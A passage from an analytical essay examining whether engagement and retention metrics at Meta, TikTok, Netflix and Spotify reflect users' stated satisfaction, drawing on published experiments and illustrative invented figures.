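The other Meta test had much smaller effects. Sessions per user rose 0.03%, or about one additional session in 3,300, with a margin of error from 0.004% to 0.056%. (The paper calls its figures both percentages and percentage points, but percentages make more sense because sessions per user is a count.) Complaints changed more, with users reporting 1.36% less content and pressing "not interested" 2.6% less often. That pattern would make sense if the demotions had more effect than the boosts, although the researchers didn't test them separately.

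Bakhshi and colleagues list only the statistically significant changes, which don't include watch time or any survey answer. They trained their system on whether people intended to return for more videos like the one they had seen, but they don't report whether more people said so afterwards. The test therefore shows that engagement rose and complaints fell, but not whether stated satisfaction improved. Although the title refers to "long-term user value", they acknowledge in the conference version that one-day predictions and a 14-day test don't establish longer-term effects on users.

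TikTok's published results are nearly all about unwelcome content. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%. The 0.01% gain in retention comes from a separate experiment in which the engineers switched off improvements to the model for some users. Yu and colleagues present the survey like rate as their measure of overall satisfaction, but they don't report how it or watch time changed. People may have been just as engaged after the launch, or slightly less so.

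### Why both numbers tend to rise in published tests

Kuaishou and Facebook Reels judged the outcome by real survey answers from people in the test, so it's unlikely that their models merely relabelled engagement. But each company trained and judged its system on the same question. A recommender trained on ratings of interest match should find videos that get better ratings for interest match. Those ratings don't measure whether people would also call the videos worth their time, or whether they'd be happier with the evening as a whole.

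Meta could have checked this easily because it already used three survey questions. It could have trained a recommender on one question and surveyed the test group with another, or added a user-level survey. None of the four publications reports such a test.

One or two weeks is also a short test. After YouTube demoted tabloid videos, watch time fell before it rose, so a seven-day result can have the wrong sign. The results here could overstate the benefit, because people may enjoy a change in their feed at first just because it's new, or understate it, because people may need longer than a week to notice that their feed has improved.

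These tests are also a selected sample, which makes them weaker evidence about the correlation across changes. Company employees wrote all four publications, mostly about systems their company went on to use. A change that raised satisfied answers by 1% and cut watch time by 1% would have been much less likely to launch, and engineers would have had less reason to write about it. Suppose a company tries 100 changes that all raise satisfaction, and watch time rises in half of them and falls in the other half. If it launches and publishes only those that raise both, readers will see 50 successes and no conflicts, although the two measures were unrelated across the 100 changes.

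## Do viewing and retention at Netflix stand for satisfaction?

Netflix sells subscriptions, and its researchers treat a member's decision to keep paying as the sign that the member is satisfied. Few members cancel in any given month, so the company mostly relies on what people watch, which responds sooner. Its researchers have published some evidence that short-term measures can help it improve long-term ones, but much less about whether either kind tracks the satisfaction members report.

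The argument is partly commercial. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt made it in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), when Netflix's revenue came only from monthly fees and members could cancel very easily. They reasoned that maximizing revenue through product changes was therefore "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members got from the product. In *Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021), Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues called satisfaction "tightly coupled" to the likelihood of staying. Netflix's Justin Basilico was slightly more careful in a talk, saying that satisfying members would "hopefully" maximize retention.

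Retention has an advantage over a star rating, because a member who keeps paying has weighed the service against its price and the alternatives. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self is also more likely to decide about a subscription than about opening a free app. But a subscription continues until someone cancels it, so members who never consider cancelling also count as satisfied.

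### From star ratings to viewing

When Netflix mainly sent out DVDs by post, it tried to predict how many stars out of five a member would give each film. A rating was the main evidence that the member had watched the disc. In 2006 the company offered $1 million to the first team that could improve its recommendations by 10%, and a team won it in 2009 (Kellogg Insight, *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, 2026). The star ratings resembled answers to a survey about individual films, except that members volunteered them.

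Streaming gave Netflix records of what people watched, when and on which device they watched it, and which recommendations they passed over. By 2015, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt believed there were much better ways to help people find videos than focusing on those with high predicted ratings. They attributed this to the new data and the company's experience, but gave no figure for how much the videos people rated highly differed from the ones they watched.

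Predicted ratings and viewing will probably differ somewhat, because a predicted rating estimates how much someone would like a film after watching it, not whether they would start it tonight. For example, if Netflix showed 100 members a demanding documentary, two might play it and rate it 4.8, while 20 might play a sitcom and rate it 3.9. Ranking by predicted rating would put the documentary first, even though 98 members would not play it. Ranking by viewing would serve more members, but it would still favour the sitcom if its 20 viewers rated it 2.0.

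Netflix also distrusted what people said because their judgments had misled it before. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that customers asked for as much choice as possible, but a few compelling choices worked better. They also described two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People tended to prefer the list that looked more relevant and included the original version of the series, but the other list, which favored popular titles more, did better in the A/B test.

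This is weak evidence against asking members about satisfaction. People were judging a list at a glance, which is much harder than judging a programme they have just watched. Netflix also picks the winners of its tests by viewing and retention, so the result doesn't show which list left viewers happier.

### Why retention is hard to move

Netflix's retention was already so high in 2015 that only a very meaningful improvement could raise it by even 0.1 percentage points. A low single-digit percentage of members cancelled each month, and many of those cancellations came from failed payments. If 2% of members leave in a month and half of them leave because a payment failed, only 1% of members have chosen to leave. Raising retention by 0.1 points then means persuading one in ten of those who chose to leave to stay.

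Such a change is also hard to detect. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated that if half of a test's members are still subscribed when it ends, Netflix needs roughly two million members per group to measure a difference of 0.1 percentage points in retention. But with groups of that size, the difference is only twice its standard error, so the test would detect it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3.9 million members per group.

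Viewing is easier to change than retention, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that improving it was "strongly correlated" with improving retention. They meant a correlation across changes, but published no coefficient. Their tests usually ran for two to six months, much longer than the published tests at Kuaishou and Meta. Each year several changes raised both overall viewing and retention, but more changes raised viewing without a detectable effect on retention. Those changes may have affected retention too little to detect, or not at all.

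Netflix's practice of repeating some tests could make viewing and retention look more closely linked than they are. When a test showed higher retention but no rise in viewing, the team tended to assume the result was due to chance and ran the test again. This was sensible, because the gain usually failed to repeat. But a change that truly improved retention by helping people watch less and enjoy it more would have had to succeed in two tests before launch, while a change that raised both measures could launch after one.

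Viewing hours are biased toward long series. Someone who discovers a film might watch for two hours, while someone who discovers a long series might watch for 60. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt thought that counting hours gave the series far too much credit, and that counting each new title once probably gave the film too much. YouTube's valued watch time is similarly biased toward podcasts over short repair videos.

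### How Netflix scores a recommendation

Retention can help judge a finished recommender, but it is a poor training signal because you can't tell from a member's decision to stay which recommendations helped. Pan, Tang and colleagues explain how Netflix scores individual recommendations instead in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (2024).

They describe the recommender as a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the system chooses titles to show on each visit and learns from the rewards. The simplest reward is 1 if the member plays the title and 0 otherwise. It makes a strong baseline, but optimizing it too hard promotes clickbait. Netflix therefore uses a proxy reward that combines several actions:

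reward = f(play, completion, thumbs up or down).

The post doesn't include the function. In an invented example, playing a title adds 1 point, finishing it adds 3, and finishing a season within a week adds another 2. A thumbs-up adds 3 and a thumbs-down subtracts 5.

| What the member does | Reward for plays alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plays one episode and stops | 1 | 1 |
| Finishes the season in a weekend | 1 | 6 |
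| Finishes in a weekend, thumbs-up | 1 | 9 |
| Finishes over six weeks, thumbs-down | 1 | −1 |

A reward based on hours would be the same for everyone who finished the season. The combined reward distinguishes members who raced through it from those who finished it but disliked it, so the system learns to recommend fewer similar titles to people like those who disliked it.

Netflix still has to decide what each action means. A thumbs-down after the last episode is fairly clear, but finishing a season in a weekend could reflect delight or the late-night viewing that Goodrow said he would regret the next day. Netflix could ask a sample of people who finish a season quickly whether they were glad they did, but the post doesn't mention such a survey.

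#### Predicting feedback that arrives late

A member may watch a few minutes of a show on the first day and take several weeks to finish it. If Netflix waited for the complete record, its recommender would fall out of date, which is especially harmful for new titles. Netflix therefore predicts the missing actions from what the member has done so far. With the invented points above, if a member has watched two episodes and has a 60% chance of finishing, the expected reward is 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 points. If the chance rises to 90% after five episodes, the expected reward rises to 3.7.

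Netflix predicts missing thumbs ratings in the same way, since many people finish a show without rating it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions depend entirely on observed behaviour. They think a simple reward based on thumbs is easier to reason about than a complicated one based on viewing patterns, and that it can help correct for biases in who gives feedback. The danger, as with predicted survey answers, is that if the model predicts a thumbs-up mainly from fast viewing, the reward counts fast viewing twice.

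#### Testing a new reward

To change the reward, the team forms a hypothesis about what an action means, defines a new reward, trains a recommender on it and runs an A/B test. The test matters because recommenders that did better on past data often had flat or even negative results with real members. Steck and colleagues had seen the same problem with some very large improvements on past data.

Pan and colleagues say this usually happens when the proxy reward isn't fully aligned with long-term satisfaction, so a better model optimizes more effectively for the wrong thing. That would be an example of Goodhart's law. Another possible explanation is that a test on past data assumes people would have played the same titles if they had seen different recommendations. A new recommender can fail for that reason even if its reward is good. In either case, the decision is based on the A/B test. The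 post says that the test's metrics "can quantify long-term member satisfaction" but doesn't name them. It does say that retention remains the company's ultimate goal.

### Learning from past experiments

Netflix runs thousands of A/B tests a year, so it can look for short-term metrics that have moved together with long-term ones. But shared noise distorts the comparison by adding (4/n) × the covariance across users, where n is the number of members in each test (see the formula from Bibaut and colleagues in the first section).

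The invented figures below compare clicks and finished titles as possible indicators of retention, using comparable scales. Members who click a lot tend to stay, but changes that raise clicks tend to lower retention because they add clickbait.

| Covariance with retention | Clicks | Finished titles |
|---|---|---|
| True effects of changes | −1 | 2 |
| Across members | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Noise, 1 million members per test | +8 | +2 |
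| **Observed, 1 million per test** | **7** | **4** |
| Noise, 16 million members per test | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| **Observed, 16 million per test** | **−0.5** | **2.1** |

In tests with a million members each, clicks look like the better guide, even though following them would drive people away. More tests of the same size don't help, because they only make the company more certain of the figure of 7.

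Bibaut and colleagues' simplest correction is to subtract the noise. Netflix can estimate the covariance across members very precisely from its whole user base, so it can calculate the 8 and recover 7 − 8 = −1. This assumes that the covariance across members is the same in every test. A second method avoids that assumption by comparing each member's outcome with an effect estimated from everyone else in the test, so that no member's noise affects both numbers, but it takes far more computation. A third method is more precise, but it can give badly wrong results if a change affects the long-term metric other than through the short-term one.

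The researchers shrank real Netflix tests and tried to recover the original relationship by subtraction, which removed a median of about 63% of the bias. This check isn't fully independent, because they had also used subtraction to establish the original relationship from the full-size tests.

#### Choosing what to launch

Netflix then used this work to change which experiments it launches. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, reanalysed 123 past tests of changes meant to raise engagement. They asked how much the long-term metric would have gained in total if Netflix had decided every test by a different rule.

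Adding up the gains of the winning versions would exaggerate the total, because some versions win by luck. The researchers therefore split each test's members into parts, picked a winner using all but one part, and measured its gain in the part left out. A rule that used a new proxy metric alongside the old one would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33%. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence falls just short of the usual 5% standard, but Netflix adopted the rule.

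Their formulas also show why a company that cares only about retention might still do better by following viewing. Assume that true effects follow a normal distribution around zero, and that Netflix launches every change with a positive measured effect. The average gain in retention is then proportional to

correlation of true effects × √(share of the measured variance that is real).

If only 5% of the variance in measured retention effects is real, the measured effects correlate with the true ones at √0.05 = 0.22. If half of the variance in measured viewing effects is real, and the true effects on viewing and retention correlate at 0.5, measured viewing effects correlate with true retention effects at 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35. Choosing changes by measured viewing would then raise retention 58% more than choosing them by measured retention. About 38% of the launched changes would still lower retention,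 compared with 43% if they were chosen by measured retention.

This is a good case for proxies in general, but we can learn little from it about satisfaction, because Chou and colleagues don't name the metrics in their Netflix study, and their examples of a long-term goal are retention and revenue.

### What the recommender adds

A more recent study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much people would watch if Netflix's recommendations were worse. It uses 35 days of viewing by about two million American members, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. All the researchers except the economist Guy Aridor worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and Aridor had been a paid contractor.

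Their model gives each title a weight for each member on each day. The weight depends on the member's viewing history and rises if Netflix recommends the title, especially in a prominent position. The member's chance of watching a title is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, including a weight of 1 for watching nothing on Netflix.

For example, suppose one title has a weight of 0.1 and all the others together have 0.9. The member watches that title with a probability of 5% and watches something with a probability of 50%. If a recommendation triples the title's weight to 0.3, those figures rise to 13.6% and 54.5%. Of the 8.6 points the title gains, about 4.5 come from days when the member would have watched nothing, and the rest come from other titles. A recommender therefore adds less to total viewing than to viewing of the titles it recommends.

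The researchers checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix showed certain kinds of titles more often and others less, with about a million members in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of which titles would gain or lose viewers correlated with the actual changes at 0.86. They then simulated three simpler recommenders:

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
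|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorization predicts a member's tastes from patterns in what many members watched, and Netflix relied on it about ten years earlier. The researchers used a basic, untuned version, so a carefully built one might have lost less than 4%. But they think their estimates of the losses could be too low, because members who trusted the current recommendations would probably trust worse ones less.

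Engagement here means the chance that a member watches anything for a minimum time on a given day. With these losses, someone who watches on 20 days a month would instead watch on about 17, 18 and 19 days, respectively. The study doesn't estimate how long they would watch or whether they would enjoy it.

It does show that the recommender does more than make titles visible. Members who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than average members would be without the recommendation. The researchers attribute 51% of this difference to those members' existing tastes, 7% to the effect a recommendation has on anyone, and 42% to choosing members on whom a recommendation has a larger effect than usual. Moderately popular titles gained most. This suggests that Netflix matches people with titles they are inclined to watch, as one would hope if viewing reflected satisfaction. But a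 recommender that was very good at finding what tempts people would produce the same pattern.

Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much members benefit. They call engagement and diversity strong proxies for value to the firm because both correlate with long-term satisfaction and retention. Their citations for this include a paper by Bibaut and colleagues, which does not name its two Netflix metrics and reports no survey. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that the link between varied viewing and consumer satisfaction came from research on other streaming platforms.

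### Other reasons to stay

Retention measures satisfaction only if dissatisfied members leave. Some dissatisfied members stay out of habit or because they forget to cancel. Others stay to finish one series and ignore everything else. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt noted that many accounts have several users in one household, so a parent who never finds anything to watch may keep paying because the children watch every day. Netflix personalizes recommendations for each profile, but the household keeps or cancels the whole account.

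Forgetful members, shared accounts and failed payments make it risky to infer satisfaction from the level of retention. They distort an A/B test less, because random assignment spreads them about evenly between the groups. If the test group then retains more members, the change led more of them to stay. When the change is a better ranking of films, the most plausible reason is greater satisfaction.

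Higher retention is weaker evidence of satisfaction when a change can affect retention in another way. Todd Yellin of Netflix said in an interview with Rob Markey that a team pursuing short-term retention would be tempted to make the "cancel" button less obvious. That would raise retention without raising satisfaction. A recommender could do a milder version of this by steering people to long series with cliffhangers shortly before their next payment.

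Retention also mostly reflects the satisfaction of members who are close to cancelling. In a hypothetical group of 100 members who pay $15 a month, 90 value the service at $40, and 10 value it at $14 and are about to leave. A change to the recommendations lowers the value to $30 for the 90 and raises it to $16 for the 10. Retention rises from 90% to 100%, while the total value falls from $3,740 to $2,860. Netflix would launch this change, though nine in ten members would be less satisfied. Viewing might reveal the loss, but only if the 90 also watched less.

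Netflix also can't establish that viewing tracks satisfaction just by showing that viewing correlates with retention and retention with satisfaction. If both correlations are 0.5 across changes, the correlation between viewing and satisfaction can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If both are 0.8, it must be at least 0.28. Netflix hasn't published either correlation, and the one between retention and satisfaction can't be assumed. Bakhshi and colleagues found at Meta that "worth your time" answers didn't improve predictions of who came back the next day, although returning to a free app is a different decision from paying for another month.

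Survey answers could settle much of this, but the Netflix papers on recommendations and experiments contain very few. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt cite consumer research showing that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, which is a finding about browsing. They don't compare satisfaction answers with viewing or retention, and neither do Pan, Bibaut, Chou, Zielnicki and their colleagues. Netflix may well have such data. To show that its measures stand for satisfaction, it would need to publish how ratings of the service differ between members who stay and those who leave, and whether the changes that raised viewing or retention in its tests also raised those ratings.

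## When does listening on Spotify predict what listeners say?

Spotify has published some of the survey evidence that Netflix's papers lack. Its researchers asked users of the app's home page why they were there and how happy they were with it, then tried to predict satisfaction from behaviour. A model that treated everyone's behaviour alike did little better than chance, but predictions improved a lot when the model could weigh each action differently depending on what the listener wanted. A Dutch video service that repeated the study found a weaker effect. Spotify has also changed its podcast recommendations to encourage lasting habits, but the published tests of that change measured only listening.

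### The home page survey

Rishabh Mehrotra, Mounia Lalmas and colleagues at Spotify published the survey study in 2019, and Lalmas and Mehrotra (2021) summarize it in *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations*. Spotify's home page consists of rows of playlists, artists and other audio. One row may contain recent favourites, and another may contain unfamiliar music. Spotify has to guess what the user is looking for on the home page because there is no search query.

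The researchers first interviewed twelve users in person to learn why people open the home page, then ran a survey inside the app. *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke, 2023), which describes the Dutch repeat of the study, gives further details. Spotify sampled three million American iPhone users and showed them the survey when they returned to the home page from another part of the app. It asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and choose one reason for visiting the page. About 4.5% responded, and a third of these said they were very satisfied.

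Respondents could also describe a reason in their own words, and an algorithm grouped these descriptions. The researchers ended up with eight intents:

- The home page was just the first screen that appeared.
- The user wanted quick access to playlists or saved music.
- The user wanted to discover new music to play now.
- The user wanted music for a mood or activity.
- The user was looking for something specific.
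- The user wanted background music.
- The user wanted to save new music or follow new playlists for later.
- The user wanted to explore artists or albums more deeply.

The data contain 200,000 judgments about intent and satisfaction from 116,000 users. Since each user saw the survey at most once, the 200,000 probably counts answers to the two questions separately, which would mean about 84,000 people answered both. More than 95% of the sampled users didn't respond, so the results may overrepresent satisfied listeners, as Google's surveys did.

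The behavioural signals fell into four groups: measures of time, such as session length; counts of what the user played; counts of how many rows of the page the user interacted with; and ratios, such as clicks per item played.

### One action with two meanings

Lalmas and Mehrotra use scrolling to illustrate why intent matters. When someone wants to play music immediately, scrolling can mean the page has failed to show the right thing, but when they want to browse, it can mean the page is full of interesting music. Lalmas and Mehrotra don't report how scrolling related to satisfaction for each intent, so the figures below are invented.

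| | Scrolled a little | Scrolled a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted saved music quickly | 80 of 100 satisfied | 40 of 100 satisfied |
| Wanted to browse | 40 of 100 satisfied | 80 of 100 satisfied |
| Everyone | 120 of 200 satisfied | 120 of 200 satisfied |

An analyst who doesn't know the users' intents sees 60% satisfaction in both columns and concludes that scrolling is irrelevant. That analyst can do no better than guess that everyone is satisfied, which is right 60% of the time. Knowing the intent but ignoring scrolling doesn't help, because 60% of each group is satisfied. An analyst who uses both can predict that the quick users who scrolled a little and the browsers who scrolled a lot are satisfied and the rest are dissatisfied, which is right 70% of the time.

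Spotify's researchers compared three models that differ in just this respect. The global model treats intent as one more input:

log-odds of satisfaction = baseline + a × (scrolling) + b × (session length) + … + c(intent)

In this model, intent raises or lowers the prediction, but scrolling has the same effect, a, for everyone. The second approach trains a separate model for each intent, so that a can be positive for browsers and negative for people in a hurry. This works badly for intents with few survey answers. The third approach, a multi-level model, lets effects differ between intents but assumes that they come from a common distribution. If 50 answers suggest a very unusual effect for one intent, the model moves its estimate towards those for the other intents.

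The global model predicted satisfaction not much better than random guessing, and it did even worse without intent as an input. The separate models did much better. The multi-level model was over 20% more accurate than the global model. It also beat seven of the eight separate models by 4% to 14% and roughly matched the other.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the summary doesn't give the underlying accuracy. If the global model was right 55% of the time, for example, a relative improvement of 20% would raise that to 66%, leaving about a third of predictions wrong. Bénédict and colleagues point out that the original researchers didn't calculate uncertainty intervals. Those researchers also added artificial examples of dissatisfied users to balance the data. If they did this before setting test data aside, near-copies of the same answers could have appeared in both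 training and testing, making the models look more accurate than they were.

The models also compare different people, since each person took the survey once. Listeners who save many songs may be happier with Spotify just because they love music.

### Why a short visit can be a success

The signals that best predicted satisfaction differed between intents. When people wanted quick access to saved music, the best predictors included how long they took to succeed and how long they stayed. Neither was informative for people who wanted background music, probably because people who have put the phone away give few signs of whether they like the music. For people exploring artists in depth, saving or downloading tracks mattered more.

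Time spent on a discovery playlist is a poor measure of its success because listeners can save songs and play them elsewhere later. Suppose Ana plays eight minutes of a playlist of unfamiliar songs, saves two and leaves. Over the next month she plays each of them ten times, for a total of 70 minutes. Ben leaves the same playlist on for an hour while he cooks, and never plays any of the songs again. Ana came to find music for later and found two songs she evidently likes, but most of the benefit came on other days and in another part of the app. Judged only by time on the playlist, Ben's visit would be more than seven times as successful as hers.

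Ben may have been just as satisfied if he only wanted something to listen to in the kitchen. If Ana had left after eight minutes without saving anything, she might well have disliked every song. A short visit can be a good sign when the listener wanted to collect music and did, but it isn't one in itself.

In Spotify's data, people who wanted to discover new music to play now tended to play fewer songs, and for less time, than other users. A company that judged the home page by listening time would have counted many of these visits as poor, even if the listeners found something they loved.

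*Understanding and Evaluating User Satisfaction with Music Discovery* (Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2018), a separate Spotify study, also examined discovery, which it defined as finding and playing content the user hadn't known before. According to Bénédict and colleagues, Spotify sent the study's survey by email and 4.6% of users responded, nearly the same rate as in the app. Email evidently didn't solve the problem of nonresponse.

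How to interpret listening time depends on the kind of playlist as well as the listener's intent. Mehrotra and Carterette (2020) note in their conference slides, *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 4*, that people play sleep playlists for longer than the average playlist, and that jazz listeners play all kinds of playlists for longer than other users do. Half an hour could be disappointing for a sleep playlist but very good for a playlist of new pop singles. Spotify's researchers therefore grouped similar users and similar playlists and let a recommender's reward depend on both. This corrects for differences in how long people usually listen, but it doesn't show whether a particular listener wanted to fall asleep or find a song.

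### Intent has to be guessed

The improvement in Spotify's study came from using intents that users had reported. In ordinary use, almost nobody tells the app why they opened it, so the system would have to predict the intent too. Bénédict and colleagues cite a study at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, which found that a simple model could predict intent early in a visit.

Predicting intent from the same behaviour used to judge satisfaction can remove the benefit of knowing intent. In the scrolling example, suppose a system classifies everyone who scrolls a lot as browsing and everyone else as in a hurry. It then predicts that all 400 users are satisfied, because each appears to be doing what a satisfied person with that intent would do. It is right 60% of the time, the same as with no knowledge of intent. Its errors include the 60 frustrated people who scrolled in search of a saved playlist,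 whom it mistakes for satisfied browsers.

The system has to infer intent from other clues, such as the time of day, the user's habits or the page they came from. If these identify intent only roughly, predictions of satisfaction will improve by less than Spotify measured.

Reported intents may not be perfect either. Users answered in the middle of a visit, when they already knew how it was going. Someone who had failed to find a particular song might have given up and said they were looking for background music.

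### Repeating the study on a video service

Bénédict and colleagues repeated the study at Videoland, a Dutch subscription service with a little over a million users and a few thousand titles. Between November 2021 and January 2022, people who logged in on a desktop browser had a 20% chance of being selected for the survey. The first question was "How happy are you with your experience on the homepage today?", which people answered by choosing one of five smiley faces. The second was why they were using the page, and they could pick several reasons. About 3% responded, which left 2,632 sessions with answers to both questions.

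The researchers divided the intents into decisive ones, such as continuing a series or finding a specific title, and explorative ones, such as looking for something new. The most common intent was continuing something already started. People chose 2.18 intents on average, so Spotify's rule of one intent per visit looks rather restrictive, at least for video.

#### What carried over

Most ratings were high, as at Spotify, and people behaved differently depending on what they wanted. Users who meant to continue a series interacted least with the page but watched a lot. Those looking for something new played many trailers but didn't watch more than others. However, the correlations between intents and behaviours were small, at most about 0.12.

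The relationship between a behaviour and satisfaction also depended on the intent. For most decisive intents, searching and clicking around went with lower satisfaction. People looking for a genre were less satisfied when they had to search, but more satisfied when they spent time reading descriptions of series. Counting all page visits as engagement would therefore mix visits linked to higher satisfaction with visits linked to lower satisfaction.

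Spotify users who wanted to get to know an artist played music for longer and didn't click much, while Videoland users who wanted something new clicked around before choosing. Listening time may be a more direct record of exploration than viewing time, because a song takes a few minutes to try and a film can take two hours.

#### What did not carry over

Knowing users' intent didn't clearly help predict who was satisfied. With or without it, the basic model for predicting ratings of four or five was 81% accurate and identified 100% of the satisfied users. It labelled practically everyone as satisfied, and 81% of them were. The researchers had set its cut-off to maximize the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. When most people are satisfied, maximizing that score tends to result in labelling everyone as satisfied, which may hide differences between the models.

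Intent looked more useful for picking out people who gave the lowest rating. The researchers tested the basic model and a more flexible one that combines many decision trees:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without intent | 87% | 16% | 26% |
| Basic, with intent | 92% | 28% | 20% |
| Decision trees, without intent | 86% | 23% | 38% |
| Decision trees, with intent | 91% | 31% | 40% |

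Accuracy, which Bénédict and colleagues emphasize, is a poor measure of improvement here. The published figures imply that only about 6% of respondents gave the lowest rating, so a model that never labelled anyone as dissatisfied would have been right about 94% of the time. Adding intent made the basic model more accurate mainly because it then labelled fewer people as dissatisfied, about 4% instead of 10%. This produced fewer false alarms, but the model also missed more of the dissatisfied respondents.

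The decision trees improved on every measure, which is better evidence that intent helps. But there were only about 160 of these dissatisfied people, roughly 30 in each of the five test sets, and precision and recall varied between test sets by much more than they improved. The results suggest, but don't establish, that intent matters for dissatisfied video users.

Sharing information between intents didn't help either, as Videoland's multi-level model performed almost exactly like the one without intent. It gave each intent its own baseline but kept the effect of each behaviour the same across intents, so it couldn't have captured a reversal like the one in the scrolling example. Separate models for each intent could have captured one, but some had only a few hundred answers to train on.

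The timing of the survey may explain more of the difference than the switch from music to video. Spotify asked people partway through a visit. Videoland asked its users after seven seconds on the home page, where most visits begin, because its researchers thought a survey between episodes would be too intrusive. Most of the recorded behaviour happened after the rating, and a user can't know after seven seconds whether the film they're about to choose will be any good. The satisfaction question came too early for the weak results to show whether viewing and satisfaction are related.

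The survey may have changed what people did. Users who reached the second question bookmarked three times as many titles per session as users in general. Some of them may have learned that Videoland had a watchlist from the survey's answer options.

### Ranking podcasts by whether listeners return

A recommender that learns only from the first play would miss most of what Ana got from her discovery playlist. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how Spotify dealt with the same problem for podcasts. Spotify had been recommending the podcasts that a user was most likely to start. The new system also predicts how often the user would come back:

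score = P(user starts the podcast if recommended) × (1 + expected return days)

Return days are the days, out of the next 59, on which the user listens to that podcast again. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of starting a celebrity interview show and would return to it on two days. Counting the first day, the score is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. A history podcast with a 6% chance and nine return days scores 0.06 × (1 + 9) = 0.6, so it ranks higher even though the user is less likely to try it.

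To estimate return days, Spotify looks at everyone who first played a podcast more than 60 days ago. It already describes each user's tastes by a list of numbers, and a linear regression finds which tastes go with frequent returns. In the first live test, the predicted numbers of return days matched the observed ones almost perfectly. The predictions could have been too high, because the regression uses discoveries from across the app, including those that began with a search, and people who search for a podcast might be keener than people who see it recommended.

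#### The two experiments

The first experiment recommended podcasts in a banner on the home screen. Editors in twelve markets each picked 3 to 74 podcasts exclusive to Spotify. During one week, every user in the test received one recommendation for a podcast they had never played, and the researchers followed their listening for 60 days. Users in the control group got the podcast they were most likely to start, and those in another group got the one with the highest long-term score. Two other groups got podcasts chosen using simplified versions of the long-term score.

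All four methods would have picked the same podcast for about 37% of users, so the comparison covers only the other 63%. The long-term method led fewer people to start the recommended podcast, but those who started it listened much more. Over 60 days, average listening to the recommended podcast was 81% higher than in the control group, and the number of days with any listening to it was 32% higher. Median listening time was also more than 80% higher, so a few extremely heavy listeners can't explain the result.

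Listening time rose more than the number of days people returned, so they listened about 37% longer on each of those days (1.81/1.32 = 1.37). Perhaps they liked these podcasts enough to finish more of each episode, or perhaps the long-term method favoured podcasts with longer episodes. Spotify's score counts days rather than minutes, so unlike a target based on watch time, it doesn't directly favour long episodes.

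A second experiment reordered a row of up to 20 podcasts near the top of the home screen for nine weeks. Tens of thousands of podcasts were eligible.

| Measure | Change from control |
|---|---|
| All podcast listening in week 8 | +1.7% |
| Listening to newly discovered podcasts in the first six weeks | +6.2% |
| Users with at least one lasting discovery in that time | +5.4% |

A discovery counted as lasting if the user played the podcast on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. These effects are far smaller than 81% because they cover podcasts from anywhere in the app, whereas the banner result counts only one recommended podcast. They probably better reflect how the change affected a typical user's podcast listening. Some of the additional podcast time could still have replaced time spent on music, which the three measures leave out.

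As with YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos, the effect on total podcast listening took many weeks to develop fully. Maystre and colleagues warn that early measurements might severely underestimate the effect on podcast listening. In the banner test, a team that looked only at first plays would have rejected the new method.

#### Returning as a sign of enjoyment

None of the reported outcomes comes from a survey. Maystre and colleagues treat a listener's return to a podcast as a sign of enjoying it, just as Netflix treats a subscriber's decision to keep paying as a sign of satisfaction. A return is more convincing evidence than a first play, because the listener has heard the podcast and chosen it again on another day.

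People can also return to a podcast out of habit, or because an episode ended on a cliffhanger. Two months after the recommendation, Spotify could have asked listeners in both groups whether they were glad to have found the podcast. The experiments show that optimizing for first plays can reduce later listening, but not how either relates to stated satisfaction.

Maystre and colleagues also propose a way to avoid giving a recommendation credit for an existing habit. For podcasts that a user already knows, the score becomes

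(increase in the chance of listening today) × (increase in long-term listening if the user listens today).

Suppose a user has a 70% chance of playing a daily news podcast if it's on the banner and a 68% chance if it isn't. Playing it today would add only one listening day over the next two months, because the user already listens most days. Recommending it therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 days. For a comedy podcast that the user has neglected for weeks, the banner might raise the chance of a play from 2% to 12%, and playing it might revive the habit and add six days. Recommending it would then add an expected 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 days. Ranking only by the chance of a play would choose the news podcast.

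The researchers examined this version using past data on three podcasts but had no A/B test to support it. The version would not credit the system for listening that would have happened anyway, but it would still count a return to compulsive listening as a success.

### Varied listening

Spotify's researchers have also studied whether people who listen to more varied music are more likely to stay. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, measured diversity by how similar a user's songs are to one another. According to Mehrotra and Carterette, specialists, who play similar songs, differ in retention and conversion from generalists, who play a wide range, but their slides give no figures.

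This is a correlation across users, so it doesn't show that pushing a specialist towards unfamiliar genres would keep them subscribed. The slides provide another reason for caution. In randomized data, Spotify found that how varied a person's listening was did not predict how well their engagement held up when recommendations diverged from the usual ones.

Another analysis in the slides compares ways of balancing relevance to the listener with diversity of artists:

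| Recommendation method | Loss of diversity | Loss of relevance | Change in "satisfaction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Diversity only | 0% | 57.7% | −32.2% |
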